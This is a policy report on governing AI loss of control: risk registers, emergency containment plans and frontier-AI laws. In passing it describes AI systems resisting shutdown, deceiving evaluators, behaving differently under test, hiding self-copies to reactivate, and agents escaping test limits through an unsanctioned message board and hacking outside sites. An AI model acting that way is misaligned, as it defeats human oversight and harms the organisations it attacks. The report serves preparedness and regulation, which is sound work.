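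Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, reach a similar conclusion from a disclosure Anthropic made in October about agents that had exploited flaws in government websites. They think it is practically impossible to get hard guarantees from the technology itself, so they want legislation and company monitoring to control how people use it. This is sensible for an agent that handles invoices, which doesn't need to browse government websites, but less helpful for a system that develops other AI systems, because that work requires broad access and considerable freedom.

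### Do the warnings rest on hidden assumptions?

Bareis and colleagues doubt that the academic literature on existential risk from AI deserves the political attention it gets. In September 2024, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, and found 233 results. After removing duplicates and papers that did not fit, they had 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

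They found bold claims with little support, including speculative models of accelerating growth and calculations of when a catastrophic tipping point would arrive. Many writers defined AI in comparison with people, as a rival that wins at games and will eventually win at everything. Others tied the danger to machines becoming conscious. One assumed that an AI system would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality, and another divided history into the periods before and after machines become self-aware.

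The papers contained much less about who owns the computers, what companies and governments choose to do with AI, and how people would respond if something went wrong. Bareis and colleagues argue that this neglect makes a takeover look like something that just happens to society. They also think it distracts regulators from present harms. They want researchers to study how people build AI into institutions before imagining the worst possible outcome.

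Much of this is fair, since regulators cannot test an argument that depends on machines fearing death. But Bareis and colleagues are less careful with political history than with the literature. They name Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, among those whose ties to the US vice president helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy, although Andreessen has publicly dismissed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

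The best reply is that the case for taking loss of control seriously no longer depends on those 81 papers. None of the eight properties that Uuk and co-authors reviewed requires consciousness. A model can resist shutdown simply because it can't finish its task once it is off, and researchers can test whether it does. Bareis and colleagues' search also didn't cover most of the experiments. Twelve of the 19 studies date from 2025, after the search, and this research mostly appears as preprints and company reports that the two databases don't index.

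*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* cites a warning from Summerfield and colleagues (2025), who compare recent research on scheming AI with the ape language studies of the 1970s. Some researchers in those studies credited apes with more language than their experiments could establish. An experimenter who reads a model's written reasoning as a plan to deceive may be making the same mistake. For a regulator, the practical test is whether deceptive behaviour continues without prompting, because a model that misleads its reviewers can do harm even if it has nothing like a human motive.

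Bareis and colleagues' complaint about missing institutions is harder to answer. The experiments measure what a model does once someone has given it a goal and some tools, but companies decide how much access to provide, how many people check the work and whether to slow down when a test goes badly. Those decisions matter most for the passive kind of loss of control, which the review of 19 studies left out. The AI Security Institute's letter also centres on them, because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hand so much of their research over to AI.

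## How do governments score and plan for a risk with no track record?

Officials who take loss of control seriously have to decide how much planning it deserves compared with floods, power cuts and pandemics. Britain compares such dangers in a national risk register, which scores each for likelihood and impact, usually based on past events. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Parliament's upper chamber, considers it uncertain "how likely or impactful" loss of control may be.

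### How the British register works

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July, is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Each risk has a lead department, usually the one that deals with the subject every day, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). Expert panels, each with an independent chair, then review the department's work.

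The department first describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. It then estimates how likely that scenario is and places the estimate in one of five bands. The estimate covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious threats, which can change faster. Finally, the department scores the impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). It considers seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and bases the score on the most severe.

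The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the example of "disease X", a pandemic caused by a germ not yet identified. The scenario assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Officials put its likelihood at 5–25% and its impact at 5.

Nobody has seen disease X, but planners can draw on the record of past pandemics. Even that record misled them before Covid-19, because they based their worst case on influenza. The Cabinet Office has since widened its approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

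Older official guidance, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), required a scenario to rest on suitable background information, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. A department could use safety tests of AI models instead, but it would have to extrapolate from a model that broke into a few organisations' systems to one that endangered a country, with no dataset to base the extrapolation on.

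### Where AI and loss of control appear

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The government's guide to the 2026 edition classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The guide also describes how AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier. Departments responsible for other risks have to show how AI might make those risks worse. The guide's list of the most significant risks has no separate entry for AI.

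The UK Government assesses chronic risks separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025 covers 26 of them and gives no likelihood bands, because officials thought probabilities worked less well for problems that are spread across society and never quite end. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and an international arms race. Another chapter covers dependence on a few large technology companies. The AI chapter omits loss of control, although its opening definition mentions that AI may be "outpacing safety measures".

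In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the science department keeps a separate AI risk register, which includes such scenarios. He did not promise that the next register would include them, and he gave no likelihood or impact for them.

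The "chronic" label suits the passive kind of loss of control, in which an agency gradually loses the ability to work without its software. But if a model copied itself onto other companies' servers over a weekend, that would be an acute risk by the government's own definition, because it would happen at a particular time and require a sudden emergency response.

### Five experts and four bands

If officials did score an acute loss of control, the score would depend heavily on whom they asked. The table shows five invented estimates for the same scenario over five years, sorted into the register's published bands.

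| Expert | Estimate | Register's band | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | Below 0.2% | 1 |
| B | 0.3% | 0.2–1% | 2 |
| C | 0.8% | 0.2–1% | 2 |
| D | 3% | 1–5% | 3 |
| E | 10% | 5–25% | 4 |

The risk's place in the register depends on whether it is scored by the median or the mean estimate, and neither choice is wrong. The median is 0.8%, which scores 2, while the mean is 2.8%, which scores 3, mostly because of expert E's high estimate.

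The score also depends on whether officials classify loss of control as an accident or a malicious threat. They score accidents over five years, which puts expert E's 10% in band 4, but malicious threats over two. At a constant yearly rate, 10% over five years is about 4% over two, which falls in band 3. Officials presumably had human attackers in mind when they drew this distinction, and a model that deceives its operators without being told to fits neither category well.

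The impact score is also limited, because a national power cut already scores 5, the maximum, and human extinction could score no higher. Officials might leave extinction out as a highly unlikely extreme. That would be reasonable if expert A is right, but much harder to defend if expert E had extinction in mind.

Real estimates can be higher than the invented ones. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm over five years if current trends continued. For 18 of them, they put the chance at 10% or more. Catastrophic harm included, for example, killing more than a million people or costing more than $100 billion. Taken at face value, these estimates would put the 18 risks in at least the same likelihood band as disease X.

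These figures are hard to accept together. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). The total would be lower if one event could count under several headings, such as a cyberattack that also caused mass unemployment. The $100 billion threshold is also far easier to reach than a million deaths. A government that used such a survey would need to ask the experts which catastrophe they were imagining.

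### The American thirty-year assessment

The United States has looked much further ahead in assessing AI. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Department of Homeland Security and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation worldwide within 30 years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which RAND researchers produced to meet that requirement and published in 2024, covers six dangers: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI.

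The American assessment therefore gives AI its own place among dangers that could kill on a similar scale, whereas the British register also has to cover severe weather and accidents. The longer period also raises the probabilities. At a constant rate, expert A's 0.1% over five years becomes 0.6% over thirty, and expert E's 10% becomes 47%. But a constant rate is a doubtful assumption for a technology that changes every few months, so a thirty-year figure for AI is even more of a guess than a five-year one.

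The act also requires a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and an exercise to test it. The strategy can be useful even if the estimates are badly wrong.

### Is a bad score better than none?

Critics of scoring can argue that a number makes a guess look like a measurement. A minister who sees a "2" next to loss of control and a "4" next to a pandemic may conclude that the pandemic is much more likely, even though the "2" reflects little more than which expert was asked. Wide bands reduce this problem, but estimates from 0.1% to 10% still fall into four of the five bands.

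The common argument that a risk without a score gets no budget is partly true. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* explains that departments and local emergency planners use the classified assessment to write response plans and build their capabilities. After the government took chronic risks out of the 2023 register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that it was now important to assess these risks, including extreme ones, thoroughly elsewhere and over a horizon of 15 to 25 years.

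A risk can receive funding without a place in the register. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, distributes up to £27 million for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But an unscored risk seems to lack an emergency plan.

A score also needs to be only as accurate as the decision requires. Suppose a loss of control would cost £50 billion, and the expected loss is £50 million at expert A's estimate and £5 billion at expert E's. A £2 million exercise that reduced the expected loss by 5% would be worth it in either case, since it would save £2.5 million even if A is right. A £500 million programme that halved the expected loss would save £2.5 billion if E is right but only £25 million if A is. Officials can approve the exercise without deciding which expert is right, but they would have to decide that for the programme. When they do, they should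 publish the whole range of estimates so that others can see how much the decision depends on the estimate they chose.

### Planning without a probability

In a stress test, officials or managers assume that a particular shock has happened and check whether an organisation could cope, so they don't need to know how likely the shock is. The British government recommends a simple version in its guide, asking companies to consider how their emergency plans would work if the power and water failed together. A hospital could similarly consider how its plans would work if its AI supplier failed.

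Scenario exercises test decisions as well as equipment. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* suggests that an organisation combine several risks into short stories, keep the most challenging one and trace its consequences from one year to twenty years ahead. Participants then choose the three most important actions to take in response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a "robot insurgency". Exercises like this can reveal that nobody knows who may order a shutdown, but they can't show how likely an insurgency is. Participants may also overestimate the likelihood of a scenario after spending a day on it.

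Governments can also question experts more carefully than in an ordinary survey by running a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 American experts on 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts were not very optimistic. The method makes it harder for one participant to dominate, but experts who share a mistaken assumption will still agree on the wrong answer.

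Planning for consequences, whatever their cause, needs the least foresight. A backup generator keeps a hospital ward running whether a storm, a cyberattack or an AI failure cut the power. The British government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams partly for this reason.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that helps explain how a government can reduce a risk without knowing the size of the threat: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Halving a country's vulnerability halves the risk, whatever the threat. But the government can't use the formula to decide how much to spend on that reduction, because it doesn't know how large the risk was to begin with. The formula also treats threat and vulnerability as separate, though the Federation acknowledges that they can merge when poor oversight turns an AI system into a threat itself.

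General preparation has a gap when the cause of an emergency can resist the response. Engineers can reconnect a storm-damaged network as soon as they have repaired it, but reconnecting a network after a loss of control might let the AI system start again.

### Emergency plans for loss of control

Research on this problem is recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to propose how the US government could detect and prepare for AI emergencies. Loss of control was one of their three scenarios. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in how governments and companies would detect, escalate and contain such an incident.

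Detection depends mostly on AI companies, which test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with few checks by outsiders. Somani and colleagues point out that a model may behave differently in a test than in use, and that modified copies of openly available models may go unmonitored. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests, better tracking of computing power, and protection for whistleblowers.

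Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, includes a warning scale that could supply one. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrections no longer work and few ways remain to contain the damage, so a government would have to start its emergency plan at level 3 or 4, when the evidence is still open to argument.

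Even the 2026 break-ins are hard to classify. They involved several companies' models, which suggests a pattern, but they happened during tests, and Anthropic found no concealment in the four cases involving its own models.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) has the most detailed plan for containment. It separates accidents, such as trading systems reacting to one another too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI system actively resists control. For accidents, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall or shut down a nuclear reactor. If a circuit breaker fails, it should leave the AI system disconnected. For a system that resists, the paper recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until people have checked that the threat is gone.

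Automatic cut-offs are much riskier when they shut down a country's infrastructure. If a detector wrongly signalled a loss of control on one day in a thousand, and real cases happened once a century, it would cause about 37 mistaken shutdowns for every real emergency. That would be tolerable if each shutdown paused one company's agents for an hour, but not if it turned off the electricity. Gruetzemacher likewise thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for the most drastic measures, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

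He therefore wants each more severe step to require higher-level approval. The table combines his plan with the findings of Somani and colleagues.

| Step | What has to happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the behaviour and confirms that it is real | Mainly the developer, with help from outside testers |
| Escalation | The developer alerts the government, which decides whether this is an emergency | The developer, then officials, with no agreed threshold |
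| Containment within one data centre | Operators isolate or switch off the system | The developer or operator |
| Containment across networks or cloud regions | Authorities disconnect networks or deny computing power | National authorities, with other countries' help |
| Containment by shutting down power or factories | A government accepts enormous damage to prevent something worse | The highest political level |
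| Recovery | Specialists remove the threat, then others restore services | Not settled |

Recovery can fail if people rush it. A hostile AI might hide copies of itself on ordinary phones and computers, with a small program that reactivates the copies once the news reports that restrictions are ending. So Gruetzemacher wants specialists to eliminate the threat before anyone relaxes containment, and systems to restart in a "safe mode" while people examine them. If specialists can't be sure they have found every copy, the surest remedy is to replace the networks and computers, but he thinks governments are unlikely to do that unless the damage is already close to existential.

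The plan's weakest point is that it leaves out detection and verification. Shutting down a power grid requires very high confidence that the emergency is real, and Gruetzemacher admits that such confidence may not come quickly. A leader might have to decide within a few hours, based on a single company's report.

### Who would be in charge?

In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan (2026), a junior minister in the science department, answered an MP's question about what mechanisms coordinate preparation for loss of control across government. He described the AI Security Institute's research and the Alignment Project, but named no emergency mechanism. One may exist in classified plans, but local emergency planners can't rehearse it if it is secret.

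Under Britain's general system for emergencies, the lead department plans for its own risks, and the COBR Directorate, a Cabinet Office team formed in 2025, coordinates the response when a crisis involves several departments. The directorate dealt with storms, a terrorist attack and a hantavirus outbreak in the year to July 2026. The government is also reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the legal framework for such emergencies, and could use the review to settle who can order a data centre to disconnect.

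The UK Government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, from July 2026, transferred responsibility for the AI Security Institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This brings the people who test models closer to the people who manage crises. It could also separate the testers from the science department's AI risk register, unless the register moves too.

The cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced in November is meant to make the most of AI's opportunities and manage its risks, according to *英国首相宣布设立人工智能内阁委员会* (Zhang, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. A committee of ministers can settle which department leads and how much it spends, but it is badly suited to the first hours of an emergency, when someone has to decide before the ministers can meet.

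Other countries divide the work differently. The American safety institute, unlike South Korea's, does not focus on loss of control, so an American official who suspected a loss-of-control incident might not know whom to call. China has added AI to its ordinary emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). In September, a national standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

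Listing AI beside earthquakes gives emergency agencies a reason to start preparing for it, but doesn't mean that anyone has rehearsed. A guide for companies that run chatbots may also be little help against a system that resists being switched off. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants Britain to take a similar step by adopting a preparedness framework modelled on its plans for biological threats, as the law firm Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* describes. The government would first secure access to information about threats from frontier AI, which the AI Security Institute can't currently demand by law.

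## Which rules now apply to loss of control and catastrophic harm?

Britain doesn't yet have the legal power to demand information about dangerous models, but the EU, California and South Korea already apply binding rules to companies that develop the most capable models. New York and Illinois will follow on 1 January 2027. All five laws rely mainly on developers to assess and report dangers, and none sets a fixed level of safety. They differ most in what officials can do when they disagree with a company's judgment that its model is safe enough.

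| Law | Start | Who it covers | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission can test a model, fine its developer, and restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for those with revenue over $500 million | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
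| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Developers of advanced systems at or above 10²⁶ operations | The science ministry can order a correction or suspension |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Independent auditors examine each company every year from 2028 |

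### The EU: companies judge first, and the Commission can overrule them

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the act presumes this for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue that its model doesn't qualify. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for instance because many businesses depend on it.

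The developer must test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. The act doesn't explain in detail how to do this, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Signing is optional. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies have to show it another way. Most large Western developers signed, but Meta declined when the code came out.

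Signatories must assess four dangers for every covered model: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each company first describes how each danger could arise and tests the model for the relevant abilities. It then compares the results with risk levels it set in advance and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Before selling the model, it sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies.

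The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A company has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, and ten days for a death. A model copying its own weights out of the company counts as a serious security breach.

Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions from the same test result. But the Commission can demand access to a model, test it, and order the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

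### California's two attempts

California's legislature first passed a much tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. That standard was vague, but a court could have found that a company had failed to meet it.

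Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in dangerous settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to models based on their size. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes the vetoed bill as a stricter version of the new law.

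California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
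- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The last item sets a legal threshold for loss of control, and the sum is close to the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues proposed as the lower limit for "bounded" loss of control. Mass job loss can't qualify. A stock market crash can't either, because the act doesn't count a fall in share value as damage.

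A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights. When it releases a frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This last duty covers the danger that a model that helps to build its successor could escape control before any customer has used it. The EU's definition largely leaves this danger out until a model is released.

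Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services. If they find that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

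### Would California have heard about the break-ins?

California defines a reportable incident narrowly. If an unauthorised person obtains a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model, the developer must report it only if someone is injured or dies as a result. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. If a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, the developer must report it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The California Assembly committee's summary of the amendments confirms that the legislature deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

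The four break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models in 2026 injured nobody, and the company found no attempt at concealment. On a plain reading of SB 53, Anthropic therefore did not have to report any of them. An incident at OpenAI in July is a closer case. Several of the company's agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the danger was great enough to require a report.

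From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report could accurately list very few incidents, even though AI models hacked several organisations in the year before. A legislature that wants early warnings needs a definition of "incident" that covers near misses, like the one Wei and Heim use.

### New York, Illinois and South Korea

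The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that, like SB 1047, would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought most of the text closer to SB 53. The final law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration for large developers had opened.

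In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028. They could be the most useful addition to California's model, because an outsider would check whether a company follows its published framework. But if auditors compare a company only with its own framework, a company with a weak framework can pass every year.

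South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of covered systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor for safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. The largest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has said it will wait at least a year before imposing any. A large company would hardly notice such a fine, but the ministry can also order a suspension, which is more serious.

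### Does reporting leave the decision to the companies?

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allies, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate in September. They want the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, and they want independent audits to be compulsory. They argue that transparency alone will keep falling short.

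SB 53 supports part of this complaint. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model that can run a cyberattack from start to finish, and then builds one. It could rewrite the framework to allow the release without any official's approval, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The act also punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. For example, missing a weekly test breaks the law only if the developer had committed to weekly tests.

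The argument for starting with reports is that nobody yet knows how to write a good design standard for very capable models. Officials who can read every company's framework can see which precautions are already common and which companies lack them, and a legislature could later make the common ones compulsory. Before SB 53, a developer that misdescribed its safety work in a blog post mostly risked embarrassment, but a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can now lead to a penalty unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

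Both sides are partly right, and the EU's law offers a possible compromise. Like SB 53, it sets no fixed safety level, but it lets the Commission reject a company's judgement about a particular model, which no Californian official can do under SB 53. A legislature that creates such a power also has to give the official enough staff and access to judge when to use it, and give the company a way to appeal.

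### Which models does a compute threshold still reach?

These laws have to identify dangerous models before anyone knows which ones they are, so most of them start with training compute. A disclosure on 4 December 2026 cast doubt on that approach. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This matters because SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning.

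SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic, because it covers any company that has trained, or started to train, even one model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded that threshold and that several of its Opus models fell below it. If so, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer", but many of its duties don't extend to the smaller models. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases one, and the act only encourages developers to report incidents involving them.

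The whistleblower rules are broader because they refer to "foundation models" of any size. Once a company counts as a frontier developer, its safety staff can also report dangers from its smaller models.

The table applies the rules to five invented cases.

| Model and developer | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, revenue of $20 billion | Covered | All duties |
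| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, from the same company | Covered | Whistleblower protection, but no release or incident reports |
| 5 × 10²⁵ operations, from a company that has never trained a larger model | Covered | Nothing |
| 3 × 10²⁶ operations, from a start-up with revenue of $50 million | Covered | A basic release report and incident reports, but no civil penalty for failing to file them |
| 8 × 10²⁴ operations, as capable as the first model | Only if the Commission adds it | Nothing, unless its developer has also trained a larger model |

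SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up that has not yet sold anything could therefore train one of the most powerful models in the world without facing that penalty.

Developers can also cross the threshold over several stages of training. If a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a first training run, 3 × 10²⁵ for further training and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, and California's act covers the resulting model. But if a new small model is trained on a large model's answers, the act doesn't appear to count the compute used to train the large model.

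### The threshold is too high and too low

Better training methods let a model fall below a fixed compute threshold without becoming less dangerous. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods discovered since then are about three times as efficient. On those figures, a developer could now match Fable 5 with about 10²⁶ operations, which is California's threshold. With one more improvement, an equally capable model would fall below the threshold and the rule would not cover it.

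At the same time, more models are crossing the compute thresholds as computing gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, likewise concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Kaplan also says in his disclosure that public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high, which makes these forecasts less certain.

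Raising the threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable but miss the efficient ones. Lowering it would catch them, along with many models that are no longer remarkable. Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and expected it to catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the number manageable but could still miss efficient models, because one company's enormous training run would raise the threshold above a rival's cheaper and equally capable model.

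Revenue is easier to check than compute and indicates which companies can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of danger, as the start-up example shows. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but a company can't know before training whether its model will reach the threshold. Test results are also less reliable if models recognise that they are being tested.

Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A lower loss means a better model. Loss falls whether the developer uses more compute or better methods, so it avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.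 This would be a voluntary trigger rule. Its drawback is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning, such as much of its skill at writing code. A regulator would also have to test every model on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

A law can combine several measures, since no single number works. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends that regulators use compute as a first filter, update it, and combine it with other measures. A low compute threshold could decide which models a developer must register and test, since both steps are fairly cheap. The test results could then decide which models need stronger precautions. The EU comes closest to this, because the Commission can add models to the set its rules cover and remove them from it.

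California's process for updating its definitions is slower. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change them, but only the legislature can act on the recommendation. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law covers them and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour definitions based on compute.

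### Three bills in Congress and a proposed ban

The United States has no federal law of this kind. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

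Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on releases, because a company would need a licence from the regulator before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would effectively turn the Trump administration's current practice into law.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least. It sets no binding federal safety standards, but the regulator could block a model. That would give officials flexibility, but companies would have little idea in advance what might get a model blocked.

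The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would have government evaluators work inside AI companies and make developers liable when a model does unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the three bills, this one deals most directly with the danger that the AI Security Institute described in its letter to Burnham, because such a limit could apply before release, while a company is using its models to build better ones.

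Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause development of advanced AI. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason magazine.

The prospects for any of these are uncertain. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the House of Representatives, including one with reporting and audit duties for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Senators were also pessimistic about their own chamber's bills, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027,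 and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed by then.

Companies are also trying to shape the result. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A weak federal law could be worse than none if it took the pressure off Congress or overrode the states, which is why the campaigners who wrote to the Senate want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

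### What can Britain compel?

Britain's AI Security Institute can test the models that companies choose to share, publish what it finds and warn ministers. It can't make a company hand over a model, disclose an incident or delay a release. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that MPs found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models for testing before release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access only after 17 days. They point out that ending this dependence on goodwill would require legislation. But a statute wouldn't remove the conflict if the US government told a company to wait and the British government told it to hand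 the model over. Britain's leverage would be the threat to keep an untested model off the British market, but a ban would also hurt British customers.

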